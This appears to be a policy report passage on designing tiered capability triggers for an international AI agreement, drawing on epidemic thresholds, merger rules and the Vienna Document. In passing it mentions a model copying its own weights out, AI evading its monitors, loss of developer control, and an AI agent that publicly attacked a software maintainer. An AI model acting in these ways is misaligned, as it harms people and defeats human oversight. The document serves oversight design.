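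In older guidance from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO 2001), the kind of trigger depended on an area's history with the disease. Where the disease was always common, health officials used a fixed rate of 15 cases per 100,000 people a week, averaged over two weeks. Elsewhere they looked for a three- to fourfold increase on the same period in earlier years, or for a doubling from week to week over three weeks. Once one area had an epidemic, they could lower the threshold for neighboring areas to 5 cases per 100,000. An AI agreement could copy this last rule. When one developer's model crosses the alarm level, other developers' models are probably close to it, so the parties could temporarily test those models more often or lower their alarm level.

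The fixed rates have done well against past epidemics, once researchers lowered them. *Effectiveness of incidence thresholds for detection and control of meningococcal meningitis epidemics*, a study of northern Togo, found that the threshold WHO recommended at the time gave few false alarms but missed many outbreaks. Thresholds of 10 and 7 cases per 100,000 both detected every outbreak without a false alarm. The threshold of 10 gave at least one more week to respond, and the threshold of 7 gave at least two. In the 1997 epidemic, vaccination could have prevented at most 65% of cases, and each week of delay reduced the number prevented by up to 8%. The study covered only two seasons in one part of one country, and the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing the results, so the thresholds would probably produce some errors elsewhere.

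*Response thresholds for epidemic meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa* (2015) again found that 10 per 100,000 worked well as a predictor. It estimated that vaccination would prevent a modest 17 cases per event if six weeks passed between crossing the threshold and protecting the population. A lower threshold or a faster response would prevent more. In the worked example, a government can likewise gain lead time by lowering the alarm level or by reacting faster, but only lowering the alarm level adds false alarms.

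These studies tested the rates and provide little evidence about the doubling rule. The case for a relative trigger in this setting rests mainly on the reasoning about small populations.

### Concentration and its increase in merger control

Competition law has an example of a rule that requires both triggers. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission measure a market's concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises this sum by more than 100, to a total above 1,800. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption.

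A merger of two firms with shares a and b raises the measure by 2ab, so combining two firms with 10% each always adds 200. In a market of ten equal firms, the measure rises only to 1,200 and the presumption does not apply. In a market with shares of 35, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 5, it rises from 2,300 to 2,500 and the presumption applies. The same increase matters more at a higher level, and a plain step trigger does not account for the level.

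This rule can require both conditions because a merger is a distinct event that somebody proposes, and without one the agencies have no deal to block, even in a concentrated market. But a firm that reaches 80% of the market by winning customers, as in history A, never triggers the rule, and other parts of competition law have to deal with it. The guidelines also allow the agencies to consider a series of acquisitions as a whole, since a company could otherwise buy up a market in pieces that each add less than 100.

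Like companies planning a merger, AI developers plan their releases and could give notice beforehand. Requiring both an absolute threshold and a relative jump might therefore be a reasonable way to choose which planned releases a government examines. But if this were the only trigger for an emergency warning, a system that crossed the threshold through gradual gains would go unreported.

### Why these rules transfer only partly

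The meningitis thresholds are based on many past epidemics, so researchers could check how often each one would have been right. AI developers have declared several capability thresholds crossed, but there is no agreed list of which advances later proved dangerous and which did not. Edelstein and colleagues could estimate the share of false alarms for Annex 2, but without such a list that share is unknown for any AI trigger.

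Experts raised this difficulty in a discussion of thresholds that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the AI Action Summit. Aviation regulators can work with very exact limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US rule that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants noted that frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, have few recorded incidents, and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the claim that AI is too new for thresholds, but the data are still missing. An early AI trigger would therefore have to start as a reasoned guess that the parties expect to change.

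The two measures also differ in that a rate of ten cases per 100,000 people describes the harm itself at an early stage, while a score on a capability index describes what a model might enable someone to do.

The fixed list in Annex 2 transfers best to AI. A country does not have to estimate the consequences of a smallpox case before reporting it, and a developer would not have to do so before reporting that a model had copied its own weights out of the company's systems. For events this rare and serious, a single occurrence seems like the right threshold for notification.

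### Chinese and European rules for AI

China's closest equivalent to a tiered trigger is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a template for developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's yellow and red lines. Yellow lines are early warning indicators, and a model that approaches one needs stronger protection and more oversight. Red lines mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

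Both lines are fixed capability levels, so a fast developer would have less time between them than a slow one. The framework partly makes up for this by recommending that developers predict a model's capabilities before they build it, using scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. A prediction that a planned model will pass the red line is a projected crossing based on the training plan instead of recent scores. It could warn of a jump that the trend in those scores would not show, provided the scaling law still holds at the new size and for the dangerous skill.

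The European Union's voluntary code of practice contains something similar. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have to define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might have a model beyond the highest one. The authorities can then prepare. An agreement could turn such a forecast into a trigger by requiring notification when the estimated date is less than, say, six months away. However, the developer would be making its own forecast and could delay notification by underestimating its progress. Outsiders can check the forecast against recent scores.

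China already has an administrative place for such warnings. Zhang and colleagues report that its emergency law divides the response to any disaster into four phases, the second being monitoring and early warning. They also report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But existing Chinese rules on AI deal mostly with content and ordinary security, so the thresholds for catastrophic risk are still voluntary.

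### Combining several measures

A hybrid can also combine different measures. Kaplan asked for several measures because he objects to relying on pretraining loss, and he wants them mainly to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some that do not depend on test scores: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company published a snapshot of its own figures. If it did so at fixed intervals, each measure could have its own level trigger and change trigger. For example, a fall in the share of agents' actions that anyone reviews might deserve a warning even if capabilities had not changed.

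If three measures each have a 2% false-alarm rate per test and are tested 30 times a year, a rule that fires on any one of them has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Requiring two of the three, in the manner of Annex 2, lowers this to about 3.5%. If each measure has a 90% chance of catching a real danger, two of the three will still catch it 97% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and, more importantly, that all three measures respond to the same danger. A model might become very good at evading its monitors without speeding up research, and a two-out-of-three rule would not fire. It makes more sense to require several measures of the same danger to agree, and to send a notification when any one danger meets that requirement.

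### An escalation test for AI incidents

The most detailed AI proposal with a structure like Annex 2 starts from incidents instead of capabilities. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) apply eight criteria in sequence to each incident and sort it into one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

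The first two criteria filter out incidents that AI did not help cause and those outside the scope of the rules. The third is a short list of events that require immediate escalation even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft or escape of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from WHO's list of always-notifiable diseases. The remaining criteria are whether the incident belongs to a pattern, the kind and severity of harm it caused, whether it is spreading across borders, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

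Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the criteria, most of them real and well documented.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage using an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualised fake images; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; planting disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
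| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

The criterion for patterns adds up incidents that are too minor to count on their own, as the CUSUM adds up small steps. At its peak, one company's image generator was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. The total might justify an international response, though no single image would. European financial regulation already requires firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions to the image generator, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category, so the result still depended on judgement.

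The psychological harm also shows why an incident rule eventually needs a relative trigger. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no starting date and exists in most countries at once, so a rule based on its presence would fire either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose escalating when such harm changes abnormally in rate, severity or distribution, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that somebody must first define acceptable baselines and the size of change that matters. Without common definitions, each developer would choose its own baseline, and companies hold most of the data needed to set a shared one.

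The ten incidents test whether the criteria can be applied more than whether they give the right answer. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria and ran the test themselves, without an independent panel like the one Edelstein and colleagues used. Even with such a panel, ten cases would be too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

The ricin case also points to a problem with the order of the criteria. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use a lethal poison, but the framework excluded the case before reaching the weapons criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, require a country to share information about an unexpected event that may become an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source". Since investigators often establish the cause of an emergency last, an AI rule could send suspected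 weapons cases to "alert" while they find out what part a model played.

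## Writing the trigger into an international agreement

Rival armies in Europe have worked for more than thirty years under the Vienna Document, an agreement with both an absolute and a relative trigger. It is a set of political commitments on military openness among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. States must announce exercises that reach fixed numbers of troops or weapons, and any state can demand an explanation of activity that looks unusual. An agreement on AI would need many of the same clauses, most of which were tested in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

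### Fixed numbers and "unusual" activity

Early warning was one of the original aims, according to the OSCE's own history. In 1975 European states agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops, and later agreements lowered the number. CVCE (2005), a research archive, reproduces the 1999 text, whose main thresholds still apply:

| | Notice to all other states | Invitation to foreign observers |
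|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious or airborne landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one of these figures is enough, and the notice is due 42 days before the exercise starts.

The procedure for unusual activity sets no numerical threshold. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* quotes it as covering militarily significant "unusual and unscheduled activities" of forces "outside their normal peacetime locations". The baseline is therefore what is normal for that army in peacetime. A worried state starts the procedure by asking for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can request a meeting with the other state and then a meeting of all 57 states, as Arms Control Association's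 *The Vienna Document* (2023) explains. The full meeting can recommend, but not order, that the activity stop.

The fixed numbers led to a long dispute about splitting exercises. *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* (Davis, in the SIPRI Yearbook) reports NATO members' complaint that Russia broke large exercises into smaller ones, each below the 13,000 troops at which it would have had to invite observers. For example, a state planning an exercise with 36,000 troops could declare three exercises of 12,000 and owe three notices but no invitations, or declare five of 7,200 and owe neither. The 1999 text partly deals with this by requiring each notice to explain how the exercise relates to other notifiable ones. That would connect the three exercises of 12,000 but not the five of 7,200, which don't require notice.

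Some of the disputed Russian exercises were snap exercises, which commanders call without warning their troops. The 42-day rule doesn't apply to these, so notice is due only when they begin. The exception makes sense, because a readiness check is pointless if the troops hear about it six weeks ahead, but it removes the early warning. In 2012 the OSCE states encouraged voluntary notice of the most significant exercises below the thresholds, but a state that was splitting exercises to avoid attention had little reason to give it.

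### The requests of 2021 and 2022

Ukraine had already used the unusual-activity procedure in 2014, but Russia failed to give detailed information, according to the US mission to the OSCE. Ukraine tried the procedure again during the two build-ups before the invasion, and its neighbours also made requests.

| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Ukraine asks Russia about troops near the border and in Crimea | Russia says it has nothing to report and reportedly skips the joint meeting, but accepts a Swiss inspection in May |
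| January 2022 | Latvia asks to inspect parts of two Russian regions | Russia declines, reportedly because of Covid-19 |
| 9 February 2022 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ask Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia | Belarus says the exercise is below the reporting threshold |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine asks Russia about troops near its territory and in Crimea | Russia misses the 48-hour deadline, according to Ukraine, and stays away from meetings on 15 and 18 February |

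When Russia attacked on 24 February, it had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine, about 21 times the threshold for giving notice of an exercise. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document made it possible to draw attention to the build-up but not to reverse it or prevent the attack. That is a partial success for a warning system, and Russia's refusals were themselves informative. But other governments could also check what Russia told them against satellite images. Satellites can't observe a model's test scores, so a refusal to answer about an AI system would leave the other side with much less information.

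The replies also show how a state can use one trigger to avoid the other. In April 2021 Russia answered a question about unusual activity by saying it had no significant activity "required to be reported", according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Ten months later Belarus gave the Baltic states a similar answer, which Estonia called "insufficient", according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). Belarus did attend the meeting that followed, but the Delegation of Belarus (2022) said there that its presence did not mean it accepted the use of the procedure.

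In February 2022, Russia argued that its exercises were scheduled and therefore not unusual, as TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless* reports. A Russian account on the site Embassy Life says Russia replied but did not satisfy Ukraine, so the two sides disagree even about whether Russia answered. An AI developer could use the same defence by forecasting a jump in capability and then calling it normal because it was forecast.

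### What the clauses have to settle

The clause should cover models from the start of internal use. If it covered only released models, a developer could use a dangerous one internally for months without telling anyone. One possible starting date is the day most of a developer's staff get access to a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used this date to place Anthropic's unreleased models on a timeline. It is rather late for an absolute threshold, because a model can be dangerous while only a small team is running it. A relative trigger also has to cover the developer's earlier models and specify how to treat companies that have none. Otherwise a developer could avoid comparison with its earlier models by moving a project to a new subsidiary.

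The clause must also specify who sends the notice if, for example, an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf. Under the Vienna Document, the state where a military exercise takes place gives notice even if none of its own troops take part. Other states must also give notice if their part in the exercise is large enough.

In practice the developer will run most of the tests, because it has the model and the computers, and outsiders will watch or repeat some of them. For an absolute threshold, the parties can allow extra tests at any time and replace an old test with a harder one, provided they convert the threshold to match. A relative trigger, however, needs the same test under the same conditions on fixed dates. If the parties change the interval between tests, they need to set a new firing level.

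Military planners know the size of an exercise in advance, but a developer often learns how capable a model is only by testing it. The notification deadline should therefore run from the first test score that meets the trigger. If it ran from the date when managers confirmed the result, they could delay the notice by delaying confirmation.

A repeat test with new questions would reduce false alarms, and the parties have to decide whether to run it before or after the notice. At history A's pace, scores rise about 0.6 points in a week, so the parties could lower the alarm level by that much to allow for a week's wait. Repeating a relative reading takes more work because the new questions might be easier. Evaluators would have to give them to the old model too, so developers would need to keep old models working.

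**What the notice contains.** For an absolute threshold, the notice could be just a yes and the field in which the model is dangerous. A notice for a relative trigger can be equally short, such as "up by at least 8 points", which does not reveal the level. But the recipient cannot check a rise without the earlier scores, and a series of scores shows how fast a developer is moving, when it stalled and how far ahead it is. Repeated yes-or-no notices also reveal some of this. If notices for thresholds of 165 and 180 arrive six months apart, the recipient can work out a pace of roughly 2.5 points a month.

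The parties can limit the disclosure by leaving the history with an evaluator whom both accept. Alternatively, the developer could send the other government a cryptographic hash of each result, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The developer would reveal the file only if the other side questioned that result. Each file would need to include random text, or the recipient could compute the hash of every plausible score and look for a match. This method prevents a developer from rewriting its history later, but not from recording a false score at the start.

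A yes-or-no notice can also hide how close a result came to the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. With a threshold of 2, a yes-or-no notice would have reported only that the threshold had not been met. The parties could instead require a notice whenever the margin of error includes the threshold, but they would have to accept more false alarms.

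Either government should be able to ask about a reading, or about a missing one, and get an answer within a fixed time. A repeat test can largely settle a query about an absolute threshold, because the query concerns one model, but a query about a relative trigger may involve a dispute over a baseline from two years ago. Given the experience with Belarus, the clause should also state that a government cannot answer a question about a rise by saying that the model is below the fixed level. Under the Vienna Document, no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, and a similar limit on queries would stop a government from using them to seek commercial secrets.

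**Who may revise the numbers.** The Vienna Document shows the risk of requiring every state to consent to changes. States were supposed to reissue it every five years but have not updated it since 2011. Before 2014 Russia proposed changes that the United States and its allies did not want, and when NATO members later became interested in updating it, Russia refused. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement controlled by a council that starts with only the United States and China. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer parties have to approve a change.

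Two governments can still deadlock over updating the numbers, which would leave the old ones in force. Numbers outdated by progress cause too many alarms, which is annoying but safe. However, an allowance for ordinary progress that was set during a faster period could hide a renewed acceleration. One compromise is to let a technical body tighten the numbers by itself but require both governments to approve any loosening.

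### Ways around the trigger

A developer that doesn't want to send a notice has several options, and each of the clauses that block them has a cost.

| Evasion | Clause that answers it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a gain over several checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) | Coverage: evaluators test the best version that exists on the test date, and a running total adds up small rises | Evaluators need a list of every internal model |
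| Postponing a test | Testing: dates are fixed, and a late test counts as a rise | False alarms when a test is late for ordinary reasons |
| Testing weakly | Testing: evaluators choose the tools and computing budget, and repeat some tests | Staff time, computing power and access to unreleased models |
| Keeping a model internal | Coverage: the duty starts with internal use | Evaluators learn about products the company has not announced |
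| Raising the baseline before a jump | Revision: recorded scores stay frozen unless both parties agree | The baseline ages |

Splitting can defeat both triggers if the developer chooses which version to submit. Suppose that in history B the developer submits weaker checkpoints that score 157, 164 and 171 at the first three tests, while its best model scores 162, 174 and 186. No step reaches 8 points, and the submitted scores do not cross the 164.2 alarm level until month 6, after the best model has passed the danger level. The running total, which allows 3 points per test, reaches 8 at month 4. That gives only one month of warning, so the rule about testing the best version matters more than the running total.

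Postponing tests affects the triggers differently. If the developer in history B skips the test at month 4, the alarm level fires at month 6, when the index is already at 186. In history C, skipping the tests at months 2 and 4 spreads the jump over six months and lowers the measured rate to 2.3 points a month, well under a trigger of 4. A longer gap between tests makes the step larger, so the 8-point step trigger would still catch that jump, but four months late.

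Weak testing undermines an absolute threshold more than a relative trigger. If every test in history A understates the model by 6 points, the alarm comes at month 10 instead of month 6, and the lead time falls from six months to two. This constant error does not affect a relative trigger, because it cancels out when evaluators subtract one score from the next.

A developer can also hide a jump by raising the baseline. If the developer in history B trains its month-0 model to do well on the benchmarks, so that it scores 156 instead of 150, an accurate 162 at month 2 looks like a rise of only 6 points. But the inflated score is also closer to the alarm level of 164.2. If a developer instead understates its scores to stay under that level, its first accurate test will look like a jump. Some of the tricks that defeat one trigger therefore make the other more likely to fire, which is a good reason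 to include both, even if neither is very precise.

Keeping a model internal is the hardest evasion to detect from outside. If the developer in history B released nothing until month 8, the public would see one leap from 150 to 198, three months after the model had passed the danger level. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on challenge inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring of AI chips to find hidden work. Most of these measures are too much for an agreement that only requires warnings, but protecting staff who report an undeclared model would add little burden.

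### Evaluators inside the company

All of these clauses require that someone outside the developer can see the readings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. If those metrics included the agreed index, an embedded evaluator could see a score the same day the developer did.

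According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It isn't clear that the narrower categories would have stopped Anthropic from removing the evidence it redacted then, because methods that speed up research may overlap with details of architecture.

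METR informs the public about risks, including loss of control, by publishing its overall conclusions and disclosing whether they depend on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it. A rival government would be less inclined than most readers to trust that judgement.

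METR also worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models. Records and interviews were enough to assess a trend, but someone checking a trigger would want to repeat at least some of the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is socially too close to the companies, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. An agreement could solve the problem of authority by making access a legal duty, as it is in bank supervision, to which Anthropic compares the arrangement. Social ties are harder to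 remove, but they matter less if the evaluator is reading a score from a fixed test than if it is judging whether a company is safe.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". This is a strong objection to a trigger such as "a serious risk of losing control", but a weaker one to a trigger based on a score on an agreed test, which evaluators can verify even while experts disagree about what it means.

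The United States and China would also have to agree on whose evaluators to use. Each would be unlikely to trust an evaluator based in the other country, such as a Californian non-profit or a Shanghai laboratory. More realistically, each government would use domestic evaluators it trusts, exchange only the notices, and check the other side through queries and its own intelligence.

### Exposing a lead and ignoring alarms

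A rival learns something about the race from any notification, which is a serious objection for whichever side is ahead. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report is also a good reason to keep methods out of a notice, but a rival can infer little about a method from a score. Knowing that a large gain is possible is still valuable, and a government that hears about one might speed up its own programme or try to steal the model.

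How much a country gives up by notifying others depends on how long the secret would have lasted. OpenAI's public warning about Astra came 27 days before the model's release, so a confidential notice on the same day would have given a rival less than a month's extra knowledge. A country gives up much more when the developer never intends to release the model. Other governments are also least likely to learn about such models in any other way, and a leading country may prefer to keep them secret. A relative trigger spreads the burden more evenly than fixed thresholds, which the leader usually reaches first, because a country that is catching up also makes jumps and has to report them.

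The other common objection is that recipients will stop reading frequent alarms. This is a fair criticism of a single trigger that gives every message the same urgency, but the tiered design limits the number of urgent messages. If an emergency notification is due only when a country's first model reaches each of two fixed levels, each government would send two notifications, however many developers it has. If each consultation covered a developer for six months, five developers could cause at most ten consultations in a calendar year. Officials can handle that many, provided the consultations go to technical staff rather than emergency staff.

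### An illustrative clause

The clause below applies these choices to the worked example. In history A, it triggers emergency notifications at months 6 and 12 and a consultation at month 8. In history B, it triggers a consultation at month 2 and notifications at months 4 and 6. In history C, it triggers a consultation at month 2 and a notification at month 8. Adding a projected-crossing condition could delay that notification but would make the clause longer.

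> **Illustrative clause on notification of advances in AI capability**
>
> 1. Every two months, on fixed dates, each Party's evaluators shall test the most capable model, released or not, of every developer listed in the annex.
> 2. A Party shall open a consultation within 48 hours if a model scores 150 or more and either (a) scores at least 8 points above the developer's highest earlier score, or (b) brings the developer's running total to 8 or more. At each test, the running total goes up by any rise in score and down by 3 points, but never below zero. A consultation covers that developer for six months.
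> 3. A Party shall send an emergency notification within 24 hours when any of its developers' models first scores 164.2 or more, and again when one first scores 180 or more. Its evaluators shall repeat the test with new questions and report the result within two weeks.
> 4. Each notice shall state the date of the test, the paragraph that applies and the kinds of serious harm the model could make possible. It need not state the score.
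> 5. If a test is more than two weeks late, the Party shall open a consultation as if the model's score had risen by 8 points.
> 6. Either Party may query a reading or the absence of one, and the other shall reply within 48 hours. If the query is about a rise, it is not sufficient to reply that the score is below 164.2.
> 7. The Parties may change the index, the recorded scores or the numbers in this clause only by joint decision. A change takes effect after six months.
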